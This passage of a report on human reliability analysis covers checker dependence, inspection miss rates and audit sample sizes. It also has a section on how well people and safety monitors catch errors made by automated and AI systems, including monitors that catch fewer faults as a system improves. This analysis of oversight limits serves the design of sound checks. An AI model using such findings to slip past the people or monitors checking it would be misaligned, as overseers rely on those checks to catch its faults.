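Swain and Guttmann chose the present fractions in the model because the results seemed realistic, not from measurements. They first tried a logarithmic scale, but for two tasks with error rates of 0.003 and low dependence, it gave a joint probability of about 0.00004, which they thought was too small to believe. They then tried dividing the range into quarters, which made low dependence look far worse than no dependence.

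Harris and Chaney's results offer a rough test of the formula for high dependence. Their first inspection missed 55 percent of the defects, so the formula predicts that the second would miss 77.5 percent of those remaining. It missed about 73 percent (40 out of 55), much closer to that prediction than to the 55 percent expected under independence. The third missed about 63 percent (25 out of 40), so the formula was too pessimistic there. Data entry seems to involve weaker dependence. Nakata cites a finding by Minton that 10 to 15 percent of typing errors survive when people enter the data twice and compare the results, roughly what the formula for moderate dependence would give.

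An analyst still has to decide which level of dependence fits. Dependence is greater when two actions are close together in time or space, when they serve the same function, and when the people involved have similar training, status and responsibilities. If the choice is unclear, Swain and Guttmann recommend the higher level. Bell and Swain suggest instead estimating directly how often the second person would catch the first one's error, then picking the level closest to that estimate.

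Bell and Swain considered a control room crew dealing with a small leak of reactor coolant. One operator reads the pressure from a chart recorder while another is on the telephone, guiding a junior colleague who is setting valves elsewhere in the plant. The probability of a misreading is normally 0.006, but stress raises it to 0.03. Bell and Swain judged that the operator on the telephone would catch about half of the other's errors, so they assumed high dependence and put the probability of an uncorrected misreading at about 0.015. If both operators had read the recorder independently, it would have been 0.0009.

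Replacing the chart recorder with a digital display would lower the calculated chance of an uncorrected misreading from about 0.015 to 0.0025. That is a cut to about a sixth, while the second operator had only halved the risk.

### Checks that exist only on paper

A checker's miss rate applies only if the check takes place as planned. Swain and Guttmann put the chance that someone fails to start a required check at only 0.001, but they assume that people misuse checklists half the time. If a misused list is no better than none, the average miss rate for a routine check with a list rises from 0.10 to 0.15.

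At one assembly plant, the procedures required an "over-the-shoulder" inspection when an assembler tightened certain parts with a torque wrench, which has a meter showing the twisting force. The inspector had to look up the correct value in a separate set of procedures, watch the meter while the assembler tightened the part, and say whether the result was right. Swain and Guttmann estimate that such a check would catch 90 percent of wrong settings.

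In practice, the assembler called over a friend who was an inspector. The inspector asked what the torque should be, and the assembler told him. The assembler then tightened the part while looking at the inspector rather than the meter, and stopped when the inspector said it was fine. Nobody had checked the torque value the assembler looked up or the inspector's reading of the meter. An analyst who gave this inspection the usual credit would underestimate the chance of failure by a factor of ten.

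The inspector turned an independent check into a "primed" one by asking about the torque. The consultancy Human Reliability (2024) uses that term for a check in which one person gives the other information that can bias the result. The consultancy also cites a 2020 review that found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors in giving medication.

Supervisors may not check at all. Suppose a supervisor tells an operator to reopen a valve and the operator forgets. Swain and Guttmann estimate a 90 percent chance that the supervisor will go on believing the valve is open. Operators forget a single spoken instruction only about once in 1,000 times, so supervisors seldom look. The remaining 10 percent allows for the chance that something other than the supervisor's checking reveals the mistake. The probability that the valve is shut while the supervisor thinks it is open is therefore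 0.001 × 0.9, or 0.0009. Since this is almost the same as the operator's error rate, Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to leave the supervisor out of the calculation.

The handbook uses the same 0.9 for maintenance workers, who forget to restore an untagged valve 5 percent of the time, 50 times the operator's rate. Supervisors in this model therefore do not adjust their trust to the real error rate, perhaps because they rarely hear of mistakes that had no consequences.

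### Walk-round inspections

An operator who tours the plant once a shift, without a checklist or a particular item to look for, has a job similar to monitoring an automated system that rarely fails. Swain and Guttmann estimate that this operator has a 10 percent chance of noticing a valve in the wrong position on the first tour after the mistake, even though the fault is fairly obvious to anyone who knows what is normal. If the operator misses it, the chance falls to 5 percent on the second day, 2.5 percent on the third, 1 percent on the fourth and 0.1 percent on each later day through the thirtieth. They assume that tours after the thirtieth day will not find it.

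Detection falls because the operator compares the valve with his or her memory of how it looked the day before, and the wrong position becomes familiar as the days pass. The numbers rest on little evidence. They come from a curve in a 1938 psychology text showing how well people in a laboratory recognised words after a delay. One day after seeing a large number of items, people recognised 25 percent of them. Swain and Guttmann subtracted 15 percentage points to account for the operator's expectation that nothing is wrong.

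For one operator who makes a daily tour, the chance of finding the valve within 30 days is

1 − (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.99 × 0.999^26) ≈ 0.20.

Three shifts, each with its own operator, raise the chance of finding the valve to about 48 percent. If a single shift had 30 different operators who each made one tour, each would have the full 10 percent chance of finding it, and together they would find it 96 percent of the time. A shift could do almost as well with seven people, each touring once a week, because Swain and Guttmann assume that an operator's chance returns to 10 percent after a week away. Sending the same operator round twice in a shift raises the chance only from 20 to 22 percent.

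A specific instruction helps most. When a supervisor asks the operator to check a particular valve, the operator almost always does. The effect is limited to that valve and that tour. By the next day, the chance of noticing the valve is back to 10 percent. The supervisor also has to know in advance which valve to ask about.

### Whether a check makes people careless

Swain and Guttmann call it a misconception that a plant might be safer without a checker because workers take less care when they know that someone will check the result. A checker who catches 90 percent of errors cuts them to a tenth, so the check would do harm only if it made the worker err more than ten times as often. A worker who normally errs three times in 1,000 would have to err more than 30 times in 1,000. Swain and Guttmann knew of no such case in the work their handbook covers.

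This reply is much less convincing for weak checks. If the checker catches only half of the errors, a doubling of the worker's error rate cancels the benefit of the check. If the checker catches a tenth, as in the supervisor's case, a rise of about 11 percent is enough.

The torque-wrench case also shows that a check can change how people work. The assembler stopped looking at the meter because the inspector was there to read it. The result was probably no worse than one person working alone, but the benefit of having a second person was lost. Swain and Guttmann's argument shows that a good check can withstand a lot of carelessness, but they had no measurements of how much people relax when they expect a check.

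### When a machine does the work

All the general values for checkers apply to errors that are directly observable and need no interpretation, such as an open valve that should be shut. Many errors made by automated systems do require interpretation. A wrong figure in a report drafted by AI can look just like a right one, and a reviewer may have to work out the correct figure to notice the error.

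Swain and Guttmann's version of the Reactor Safety Study's calibration example suggests how much an error's plausibility affects the chance of catching it. A technician's wrong setting makes three instruments in turn seem to need adjustment. The technician makes all three adjustments without becoming suspicious once in 1,000 times if they are large, but once in ten times if they are small enough to seem normal. An equally competent technician is therefore 100 times as likely to miss the error when the adjustments seem normal.

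The handbook values also assume that the doer and the checker make similar mistakes. The rule that a checker's HEP is ten times the doer's makes sense if a task that is hard for one person is hard for another. But a machine can fail at tasks people find easy while doing difficult ones almost perfectly, so its fault rate is a poor indicator of how easily people can spot its faults. Applied literally to a machine, the rule implies that overseers catch a larger share of faults as the machine improves. In the inspection studies, people instead caught a smaller share of defects when defects were rare.

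Dependence between an overseer and a machine could be lower or higher than between two people. A person and a machine have not had the same training, so the person may easily spot a mistake that no colleague would make. But an overseer who reads the machine's answer first, and has usually found it right, is in much the same position as the inspector who asked the assembler for the torque. Swain and Guttmann treat equipment failures and human errors as independent in one worked example. That assumption is reasonable for a valve that sticks, but not for a system whose answer the overseer sees before forming an opinion.

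## The arithmetic of a fallible person checking an automated system

An overseer removes some of a machine's errors and adds a few new ones, so oversight is worthwhile only if the machine errs often enough. It is worthwhile for a machine that errs once in 100 outputs, but not for one that errs once in 10,000.

Suppose the machine gets a share e of its outputs wrong. An overseer who detects and corrects a share d of those faults leaves e(1 − d). The same overseer will sometimes change a correct output into a wrong one. Correct outputs make up 1 − e of the total, and if the overseer spoils a share h of them, that adds (1 − e)h. The final error rate is therefore

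e(1 − d) + (1 − e)h.

Lonkar's *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes that firms using software to read invoices and bank statements separately count the faults a reviewer corrects, the faults the reviewer accepts, the correct outputs the reviewer spoils, and the ambiguous cases the reviewer passes to someone else. The first three are, respectively, ed, e(1 − d) and (1 − e)h as shares of all outputs. The formula has no term for the ambiguous cases, because their result depends on what the next person does.

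The detection rate d covers only faults that someone both notices and corrects, so it is usually the product of the success rates of several steps. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food assistance programme, assumes that AI flags 80 percent of the payment errors it can detect and that human reviewers correct 80 percent of those. Together they fix 64 percent of the detectable errors. If either rate drops to 60 percent, the product drops to 48 percent. Types of error that the AI cannot detect lower d further.

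### When a check lowers the error rate

Oversight helps if the final error rate is lower than e. Subtracting e(1 − d) from both sides of that inequality leaves

(1 − e)h < ed,

which means that the overseer must correct more outputs than he or she spoils. Solving for e gives the break-even point:

e > h / (d + h).

If d is 0.9, the handbook's estimate for a routine check with a written list, and h is 0.001, its usual figure for a slip in a simple action, the break-even fault rate is about 0.0011, or one in 900. The table shows what happens to 100,000 outputs at fault rates above and below this.

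| Fault rate (e) | Machine's faults | Faults left after checking | Correct outputs spoiled | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 100 | 99 | 199 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 101 |

At a fault rate of one in 100, the overseer cuts errors to about a fifth. At one in 1,000, errors rise by about 10 percent, and at one in 10,000 they rise about tenfold. Catching more faults would hardly help in the last case, because an overseer who caught all ten would still leave 100 errors. The final error rate cannot fall much below h, however good the machine becomes.

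Lowering h without also lowering d is hard, because both depend on the overseer's threshold for rejecting an output. In the signal detection example, where 2 percent of outputs were faulty, raising the threshold cut detection from 80 to 56 percent and false alarms from 5 to 1 percent. If every correct output that the overseer rejects ends up wrong, the final error rate at the higher threshold is about 1.9 percent, barely better than the 2 percent with no overseer.

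The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. If a missed fault does ten times as much harm as a spoiled output, the break-even fault rate falls about tenfold, to roughly one in 9,000.

### When a false alarm costs only time

In many jobs the overseer cannot easily spoil a correct output. A reviewer who doubts a correct figure may look it up, confirm it and leave it alone. Then h is zero, and the final error rate is e(1 − d), which is lower than e if the overseer catches any errors.

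A person need not be more reliable than a machine to be useful in checking it, because the formula does not include the person's own error rate at the task. A clerk who would get one form in 100 wrong working alone might check a machine that gets one in 10,000 wrong. In 100,000 forms, the machine makes ten errors. If the clerk catches only three of them and introduces none, seven remain.

Procedures can bring h close to zero. Suppose the first overseer, with d = 0.9 and h = 0.001, may only propose changes, and a second person approves 90 percent of the good proposals and 10 percent of the bad ones. This lowers d to 0.81, but it also lowers h to 0.0001. For a machine with a fault rate of one in 1,000, errors drop by about 70 percent instead of rising by 10 percent. The second person reviews only the proposed changes, about 19 in every 10,000 outputs. The gain will be smaller if that person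 tends to defer to the first.

Checking may reduce errors but still take more time than it saves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an essay on measuring the time that AI saves, gives an example in which a checker needs five minutes on average to find a defect that is there, a repair takes ten minutes, and a missed defect loses someone ten hours. Finding a defect therefore saves 590 minutes, so checking saves time overall only if more than about 0.85 percent of drafts (5 ÷ 590) are defective.

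### Cases that people and machines both find hard

In the formula, d is the share of the machine's faults that the overseer catches. The overseer's general detection rate can be used for d only if the machine's faults are no harder to spot than others. The handbook's dependence formulas allow for a link between the machine's faults and the overseer's misses, using a few levels that the analyst picks by judgement. Researchers at City University in London measured this overlap in breast cancer screening.

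Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled a reader who examines mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with the help of software that marks suspicious areas. Suppose the reader and the software search the same image separately. For a particular cancer, the software has some probability m of missing it and the reader has some probability r, so both miss it with probability m × r. Over all cancers, this averages to

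P(both miss) = (average m) × (average r) + cov(m, r).

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the software and the readers tend to miss the same cancers. For example, suppose that neither ever misses the easier half of cancers, and that each independently misses 50 percent of the harder half. Each then misses 25 percent of cancers overall. Multiplying these two rates gives 6.25 percent as the share that both miss, but the true figure is 12.5 percent.

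The real numbers are close to this example. In a British trial of a tool called R2 ImageChecker, 50 experienced readers judged 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once with the tool's marks and once without. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) reports that readers working without the tool missed the cancer in 741 of 2,994 decisions, or 24.7 percent. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reports that the tool missed 15 of the 60 cancers. If these misses were independent, the reader and the tool would both miss the cancer in about 6.2 percent of decisions. They both missed it in 427 decisions, or 14.3 percent, more than twice as many.

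Readers missed 14.0 percent of the cancers that the tool marked correctly and 57.1 percent of those it did not. Someone checking this tool for missed cancers would therefore have a d of about 0.43, not the 0.75 that their overall performance suggests. This estimate depends on only 15 cancers and might be rather different with another set. But a second mammography study, reported in the trade publication Patient Care, showed a similar gap. Doctors working unaided found 82.7 percent of the cancers that a tool had marked and 37.4 percent of those it had not.

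Even the best readers mostly fit this pattern. Povyakalo and colleagues separated the 15 cancers that at least half of the readers missed from the other 45. The tool marked 82 percent of the easier cancers and 27 percent of the harder ones. (These percentages imply 41 correct marks, not the 45 given elsewhere in the same paper, but the contrast is too large for this discrepancy to matter.) The six most discriminating readers found 92 percent of the easier cancers and 40 percent of the harder ones.

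All these figures describe readers who could not see the tool's marks. If readers who saw the marks had acted on every correct one and kept all their own finds, they would have missed only the 14.3 percent. They actually missed 24.2 percent, almost the same as without the tool.

One possible reason is that a missing mark reassures people. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, assembled 60 cases, including 20 cancers the tool had missed. Twenty readers reviewed the cases with the tool's output and 19 others reviewed them without it. After the researchers excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on the X-rays, readers with the tool found 33 percent of the cancers on images it had left completely unmarked, while readers without it found 54 percent. The researchers did not assign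 readers to the two groups at random, and the tool performed far worse on these cases than readers had come to expect, so the drop may be smaller in a clinic. Still, a detection rate measured when people can't see the machine's answer could greatly overstate how often they catch its misses when they can.

For this reason, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi preferred a model with two miss rates for the reader, one for when the tool succeeds and one for when it fails. They illustrated it with invented but realistic numbers.

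| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in practice | 90% | 10% |
| Tool misses the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses it when the tool succeeds | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses it when the tool fails | 18% | 90% |

Overall, this reader misses 18.9 percent of cancers. If engineers cut the tool's miss rate tenfold on the easy cancers, the reader's miss rate falls only to 18.7 percent, because the reader finds most of those anyway. The same improvement on the difficult cancers, which are a tenth of the total, lowers it to 17.1 percent. With a tool that never failed, the reader would still miss 16.6 percent unless the reader's own performance changed. Designers who want the reader and tool to do well together should therefore improve the tool on the cases where people need help, even if that does less for its average score.

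Averages can also hide opposite effects on different people. With the tool, the 44 less discriminating readers in the trial found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the six most discriminating found 14.5 points fewer of the harder ones. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoffs after looking at the data, so this result needs confirming in a new trial.

### Why most flags are false when faults are rare

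Many overseers depend on an alarm, or a second program, to tell them where to look. If it flags a share s of faulty outputs and a share f of correct ones, the share of its flags that are real is

es / (es + (1 − e)f).

The table applies this to 100,000 outputs and an alarm that flags 90 percent of faulty outputs and 5 percent of correct ones.

| Fault rate (e) | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
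|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 33% |
| 0.01 | 900 | 4,950 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 90 | 4,995 | 98% |
| 0.0001 | 9 | 5,000 | 99.8% |

The alarm is equally good in every row, and only the machine's fault rate falls. When one output in 1,000 is faulty, at least half of the flags will mark real faults only if the alarm flags no more than 0.09 percent of correct outputs.

This problem is extreme in mammography tools. Alberdi and colleagues cite earlier evaluations in which R2 ImageChecker marked about 90 percent of cancers but placed an average of 2.06 marks on each case. Fewer than 1 percent of the women screened have cancer. Even at 1 percent, ten of every 1,000 women would have cancer, and the tool would correctly mark nine of those cancers while placing about 2,060 marks in total. If each of the nine had two correct marks, one in each view of the breast, more than 99 percent of all marks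 would still be false.

The food assistance simulation assumes that 80 percent of flags are real errors, whatever the detection rate. That may be reasonable where errors are common, but the share falls as errors become rarer. Suppose a tool catches 80 percent of errors, and 80 percent of its flags are real when one case in ten is wrong. If one case in 100 were wrong, only 27 percent of its flags would be real, assuming the same detection and false alarm rates.

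When an alarm stays silent, however, the output is probably fine. In the table's second row, only about one unflagged output in 940 is faulty. An overseer who barely glances at unflagged outputs is responding sensibly to the odds, but those outputs include every fault the alarm misses.

### What a clean audit can prove

An organisation that wants to know whether its machine needs checking at all has to estimate e, usually by auditing a sample. If the fault rate is p, the chance that n independent cases contain no faults is (1 − p)^n. For a clean sample to rule out a fault rate of p or more with 95 percent confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05, which requires

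n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same rule to surgeons who reported no complications. After 100 operations without a complication, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

An auditor needs 2,995 clean cases to show that a rate is below one in 1,000. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives this figure, applying the rule to false alerts from software that looks for AI-written text. The cases have to be independent, and documents with the same author or from related prompts may not be. The auditor also has to fix the sample size in advance, not stop when the results look good. When an audit covers several systems, *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) divides the 5 percent allowance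 for error among them, so with ten systems each needs about 5.3/p clean cases instead of 3/p.

All this assumes an auditor who never misses a fault. One who detects only a share d of faults will find one in a given case with probability pd, so the required number of clean cases rises to about 3/(pd). Vets already allow for this. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* calculates how many cattle herds a country must test to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 3.5 percent are infected, using a blood test that detects 80 percent of infections. It arrives at 106 herds, close to the 107 given by 3/(0.035 × 0.8). In an early field study in Bulgaria, however, the test had detected only 59 percent of infections. At that rate, 106 clean herds would give only about 89 percent confidence.

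Suppose a hospital wants to show that fewer than one in 1,000 of its AI-drafted letters contains a serious error, and its reviewer catches 90 percent of such errors. The reviewer must read 3,328 letters and find no serious errors. At five minutes each, that takes 277 hours, or about seven working weeks. A reviewer who catches only half of the errors must read 5,990 letters, which takes 499 hours. To show a rate below one in 10,000, even the better reviewer would need to read about 33,000 letters, which would take nearly 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

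The system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate were one in 2,000, half the permitted level, the better reviewer would still have a 78 percent chance of finding at least one error among the 3,328 letters. Finding one error would not prove that the rate was above one in 1,000, but the hospital would need a larger sample to show that it was below.

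A clean result is even rarer when reviewers wrongly call correct outputs faulty. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, on tapeworm infections, considers a test that gives a false positive for 4 percent of uninfected subjects. Officials use it to show with 99 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of subjects in a region are infected. If they tested 100 subjects, they would clear a region with no infection only 8.7 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent if they tested 7,500. An auditor of AI output can avoid much of this problem by confirming each apparent fault before counting it.

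Showing that h is low takes just as much work. An overseer with a d of 0.9 improves on a machine that errs once in 10,000 times only if h is below 0.00009. To demonstrate that, the overseer would have to review about 33,000 correct outputs in a row without a false override.

### Whether detection holds up as the machine improves

The worked example kept d at 0.9 while the fault rate fell a hundredfold. If d falls too, the results are worse than the table shows. Even with h at zero, halving a machine's fault rate brings no improvement if the overseer then misses twice as large a share of the faults.

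*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) reports a similar effect in a simulation. The researchers trained a program to drive a car and paired it with a separate safety monitor, which braked if it detected an imminent crash. They compared versions from five stages of the program's training. Without the monitor, the second version crashed 0.50 times per kilometre and the fifth 0.29 times. But the monitor prevented 76 percent of the second version's crashes and only 57 percent of the fifth's, so the monitored crash rate rose slightly, from 0.120 to 0.125 per kilometre. With twice as many vehicles on the road, it rose from 0.17 to 0.20.

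The monitor could not cause crashes in this simulation, so h was zero, and it made every version of the car safer. It was also a fixed program that could not get bored or complacent. Its detection rate fell because, after the car was trained further, the remaining hazards were more often of kinds the monitor could not handle. The simulated car was far more dangerous than any real one, and Terrosi and colleagues offer the numbers only as proof that the effect can occur. But the mechanism is not specific to cars or automatic monitors.

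People may also have good reasons to check less as a machine improves. In Lijo's example, a checker who minimises total time, including the time lost to missed defects, keeps checking a draft until the chance that it still contains an undetected defect falls to 0.85 percent. The checker then catches about 92 percent of defects when 10 percent of drafts are defective, 58 percent when 2 percent are, and none when fewer than 0.85 percent are. Over most of that range, a better machine saves time but does not reduce the number of defects that get through.

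The fault rate that matters in this model is the one the checker believes. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, not people. When Lijo told a reviewer that the drafts were wrong a tenth as often as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs instead of none. Human inspectors also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are trying.

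Anyone applying the formula to a real job therefore needs a value of h for the machine's correct outputs and a value of d for its faults. The value of d has to come from the machine's own faults, occurring at their real rate, with the machine's answer in view. One way to measure d is to plant known faults in the overseer's normal work. Alberdi and colleagues suggested something similar to remind mammogram readers how their tool can fail. But planting enough faults to measure d makes faults more common than they are in the real job. With 100 planted faults, an estimate of 0.9 would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Adding those 100 faults to 10,000 outputs with one real fault among them would raise the fault rate that the overseer sees about a hundredfold.

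## How the handbook rates compare with recorded errors

Recorded errors support the handbook figure of about one in 1,000 for a simple, practised action, and a figure closer to one in 100 for tasks that involve a diagnosis or a decision. Researchers have tested the one-in-ten figure for checkers much less, and most of their counts show checkers failing more often than that.

GRS, Germany's reactor safety organisation, says a usable sample needs accurate counts of errors and of opportunities for error, as well as knowledge of the conditions. Plant records seldom include the number of opportunities.

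For a long time, analysts therefore had little choice but to ask experts. Comer, Seaver and colleagues (1984), in *Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment*, collected estimates for 35 tasks at boiling water reactors. The experts were fairly consistent, but Comer and colleagues had no actual error frequencies to compare with their answers. By 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had a data bank with 1,212 records of error probabilities, but some of these were not counts either, and an expert's estimate could look like a count. Gilbert, Reece and colleagues explain in *Nuclear Computerized Library for Assessing Reactor Reliability (NUCLARR)* that when a source gave only an estimated probability and its bounds, the data bank's method was to calculate a number of errors and opportunities that would have produced them.

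### Operators under examination

Licensed reactor operators in the US take requalification examinations, partly in a simulator, where an examiner records whether they carry out each critical task. *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure* (Gore, Dukelow and colleagues, 1995) gathered 4,071 of these results, of which 45, or 1.1 percent, were failures. Allowing only for chance, the true rate is between about 0.8 and 1.5 percent.

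This rate is about ten times the handbook rate for a simple action, but a critical task usually has several steps. If a typical task had ten independent steps, an error rate of 0.0011 per step would produce the overall rate.

Gore and colleagues then compared the results with predictions from the Accident Sequence Evaluation Program (ASEP) procedure, a shortened version of THERP that Swain published in 1987 and deliberately made slightly pessimistic. Examiners with long experience of these tests applied the procedure to 162 randomly chosen tasks and to all 45 failed ones. On average, the predicted error rate was about twice the observed one. Low predictions were about right, and most of the excess came from the high ones. Gore and colleagues could also reject the hypothesis that the predictions were unrelated to the true failure rates, so the predictions gave some indication of which tasks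 were harder.

An average error of a factor of two is a good result for a method that aims to be cautious. But the comparison covered only the procedure's treatment of actions after a correct diagnosis, and only for individuals, without credit for colleagues who might catch a mistake. Operators in an examination also know that something is about to go wrong and that someone is watching. Gore and colleagues did not try to establish whether operators would do as well in a real accident.

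### Counts from plants and simulators

In *Human error probabilities from operational experience of German nuclear power plants*, Preischl and Hellmich (2013) set out to check and extend THERP's values with errors from real work. They took errors from the events that German plants must report to the authorities, then worked out how many times staff had performed the same task. Their second paper (2016) added 30 estimates.

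The NRC has since combined these figures with many others in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a 2021 draft by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra. The draft sorts human error data from plants, simulators, other industries and laboratories into 27 tables. One table lists the lowest error rates that people achieve under good conditions. The German entries below come from that table and cover tasks that staff had performed more than 1,000 times. The two simulator entries come from SACADA, the NRC's database of operator training. The last column gives the range of true rates consistent with each count.

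| Error | Errors | Opportunities | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German plants: forget to operate a valve during a sequence | 1 | 1,470 | 0.0007 | 0.00002–0.004 |
| German plants: choose the wrong control on a panel | 7 | 8,058 | 0.0009 | 0.0003–0.002 |
| German plants: forget to operate a control in the control room | 1 | 1,347 | 0.0007 | 0.00002–0.004 |
| German plants: misremember professional knowledge | 2 | 2,088 | 0.0010 | 0.0001–0.003 |
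| German plants: skip a step in a frequent sequence | 3 | 3,067 | 0.0010 | 0.0002–0.003 |
| US simulators: fail to detect an alarm | 4 | 1,872 | 0.0021 | 0.0006–0.005 |
| US simulators: fail in checking an indicator | 3 | 870 | 0.0034 | 0.0007–0.01 |
| US examinations: fail a critical task | 45 | 4,071 | 0.011 | 0.008–0.015 |

The German rates are all close to 0.001, at or slightly below the handbook's values of 0.001 to 0.01 for omitting a step and 0.003 for doing one wrongly. But most of them are based on only a few errors. One forgotten valve in 1,470 operations is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in 300 to one in 50,000.

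The German method also has two biases that work in opposite directions. Plants may not have reported errors that someone corrected in time, which would make the rate too low. But because the method started from reported errors, it would have left out similar tasks that nobody had got wrong, which would make the rate too high. Nobody knows how far the two biases cancel out.

Error rates seem to depend heavily on how familiar staff are with a task. At one plant, the written procedure for testing the emergency feedwater supply listed the control actions in the wrong order, but operators worked out the right order from their own knowledge and made only one error in 1,200 tests. Most of the very high error rates in the German data were for tasks that staff rarely performed.

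The simulator rates are two or three times as high as the German ones, but the difference may have little to do with how well people worked. SACADA, an American database, records success or failure on a training objective, which can cover several steps of a procedure. Its Korean counterpart, HuREX, records errors at each step. Equally skilled crews would therefore appear to fail more often in SACADA.

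### The lowest rates

Across all their sources, Xing and colleagues put the lowest error rates between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 for noticing something or carrying out an action, and between one in 1,000 and one in 100 for understanding a situation. They found only a few usable results for decisions, mostly around one in 100. The ordering matches SPAR-H, which starts from one in 1,000 for an action and one in 100 for a diagnosis.

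The agreement is encouraging, but the table is not fully independent of the older estimates, because four of its 12 entries for failing to notice something are engineering judgements. One of these judgements is a rate of one in 10,000 for the simplest possible task, the same figure as in the engineers' rule of thumb. Other entries are measurements, such as military operators misreading meters about five times in 10,000 and people misreading a gauge five times in 1,000.

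Hardly any of these studies met all the conditions for a lowest rate, such as enough time, a colleague's check and no later correction of errors. Xing and colleagues therefore adjusted the results. They divided the error rate by five if people had not checked their own work or if nobody else had checked it, and by ten if both checks were missing. They multiplied the rate by between two and ten if people could correct their errors before these were counted. These factors came from their own initial estimates. A measured rate of 0.005 without any checking becomes a "lowest" rate of 0.0005, a bigger change than most disagreements between handbooks would make.

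The NRC issued the final version of the collection, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), in January and *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025) in July.

### Allowing for poor conditions

The multipliers for stress, poor training and other bad conditions have less support than the nominal values, and several results suggest that they are often too large. In the simulator examinations, only the high predictions exceeded the observed error rates. Experts estimated that poor training would raise the error rate for noticing a signal about tenfold, but it rose only two to four times in the operational and experimental data that Xing and colleagues collected.

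HEART and SPAR-H make the problem worse by combining conditions in the usual way, which is to multiply their effects. Xing and colleagues found that adding the effects usually fits experiments better. They cite Liu and Liu's analysis of 31 papers, in which multiplication tended to overstate the combined effect while addition came close to it. In the earlier HEART example, multiplying the effects of five conditions gave an error probability of 0.27, whereas adding the five increases would give about 0.03. But some combinations, such as two demands that both use up a person's working memory, can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

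Time pressure affects some tasks more than others. In an experiment in which 120 people solved geometric puzzles, it raised the error rate from 1.2 to 4.6 percent on simple puzzles and from 8.3 to 37.5 percent on complex ones. But many studies of simple physical actions found no effect, and a few found slightly fewer errors under pressure. Those studies therefore give little support to THERP's stress multiplier of up to five for a skilled person's actions, although being hurried in a laboratory is very different from being in a reactor accident. The puzzle results are more relevant to an overseer, whose job is mostly to understand and decide.

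Interruptions have a large effect, mainly on one kind of error. Altmann and colleagues, whose results Xing and colleagues include, trained people to carry out a sequence of steps on a computer from memory. People lost their place about 2 percent of the time without an interruption, 4 percent after an interruption of about three seconds, and 14 percent after one of 22 seconds. They did the correct step badly 2 percent of the time throughout. An interrupted reviewer may likewise be more likely to skip an item without becoming worse at judging the items they do look at.

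### How closely analysts predict error rates

The best-known test of the methods took place in Britain in the 1990s. Barry Kirwan and colleagues gave 30 analysts descriptions of 30 tasks and asked them to estimate the error rates without seeing the recorded ones. Ten analysts used THERP, ten used HEART, and ten used JHEDI, a quick method from the British nuclear reprocessing industry. About 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the recorded rate.

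The significance of this result depends on how much the true rates varied. An analyst who estimated 0.01 for every task would be within a factor of ten whenever the true rate was between 0.001 and 0.1, which covers much routine work. The result supports using the methods to tell a serious risk from a negligible one, but not to choose between two designs with estimated error rates of 0.003 and 0.005.

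Analysts also disagree with each other. In a European exercise in the 1980s, teams that studied the same task gave estimates that differed by more than a factor of ten, even when they used the same method. Later studies compared predictions with how real crews performed in simulators. In the international study, 14 crews at a research simulator dealt with a broken tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive water leak out of the reactor's cooling circuit. They isolated the damaged generator after an average of 15.9 minutes in a simple version of the accident and 26.9 minutes in a complicated one.

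The international study helped persuade the NRC to develop new methods. One of these, for accidents that begin while a reactor is at power, was explicitly intended to reduce variation between analysts. According to the NRC, a panel of experts estimated the error probabilities in that method. Analysts who all start from those estimates may well agree more often, but their agreement does not show that the estimates are correct.

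Crews also vary, which limits how well any single number can describe them. In the American study, four crews handling a complicated version of the same accident took 11.2, 24.5, 33.0 and 94.5 minutes to isolate the generator. Xing and colleagues left the slowest crew out of their estimate of the time the task needs, because they attributed its delay to errors of thinking. That makes sense for estimating how long the task takes when it goes well, but the slowest crew is the most informative of the four about how badly it can go.

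### Data entry and spreadsheets

Much larger counts exist for office work. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* (Shaffer, Doumbia and colleagues, 2018) describes a malaria study in Mali, Senegal and The Gambia. Two clerks separately typed in each paper form, and a supervisor settled differences by checking the original. Of about 5.5 million values, 46,190 (0.84 percent) contained an entry error.

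| Site | Values with errors | Participants with any error | Errors per affected participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambissara, The Gambia | 0.015% | 7.9% | 1.7 |
| Madina Fall, Senegal | 0.027% | 16.6% | 1.3 |
| Dangassa, Mali | 1.54% | 44.2% | 35 |
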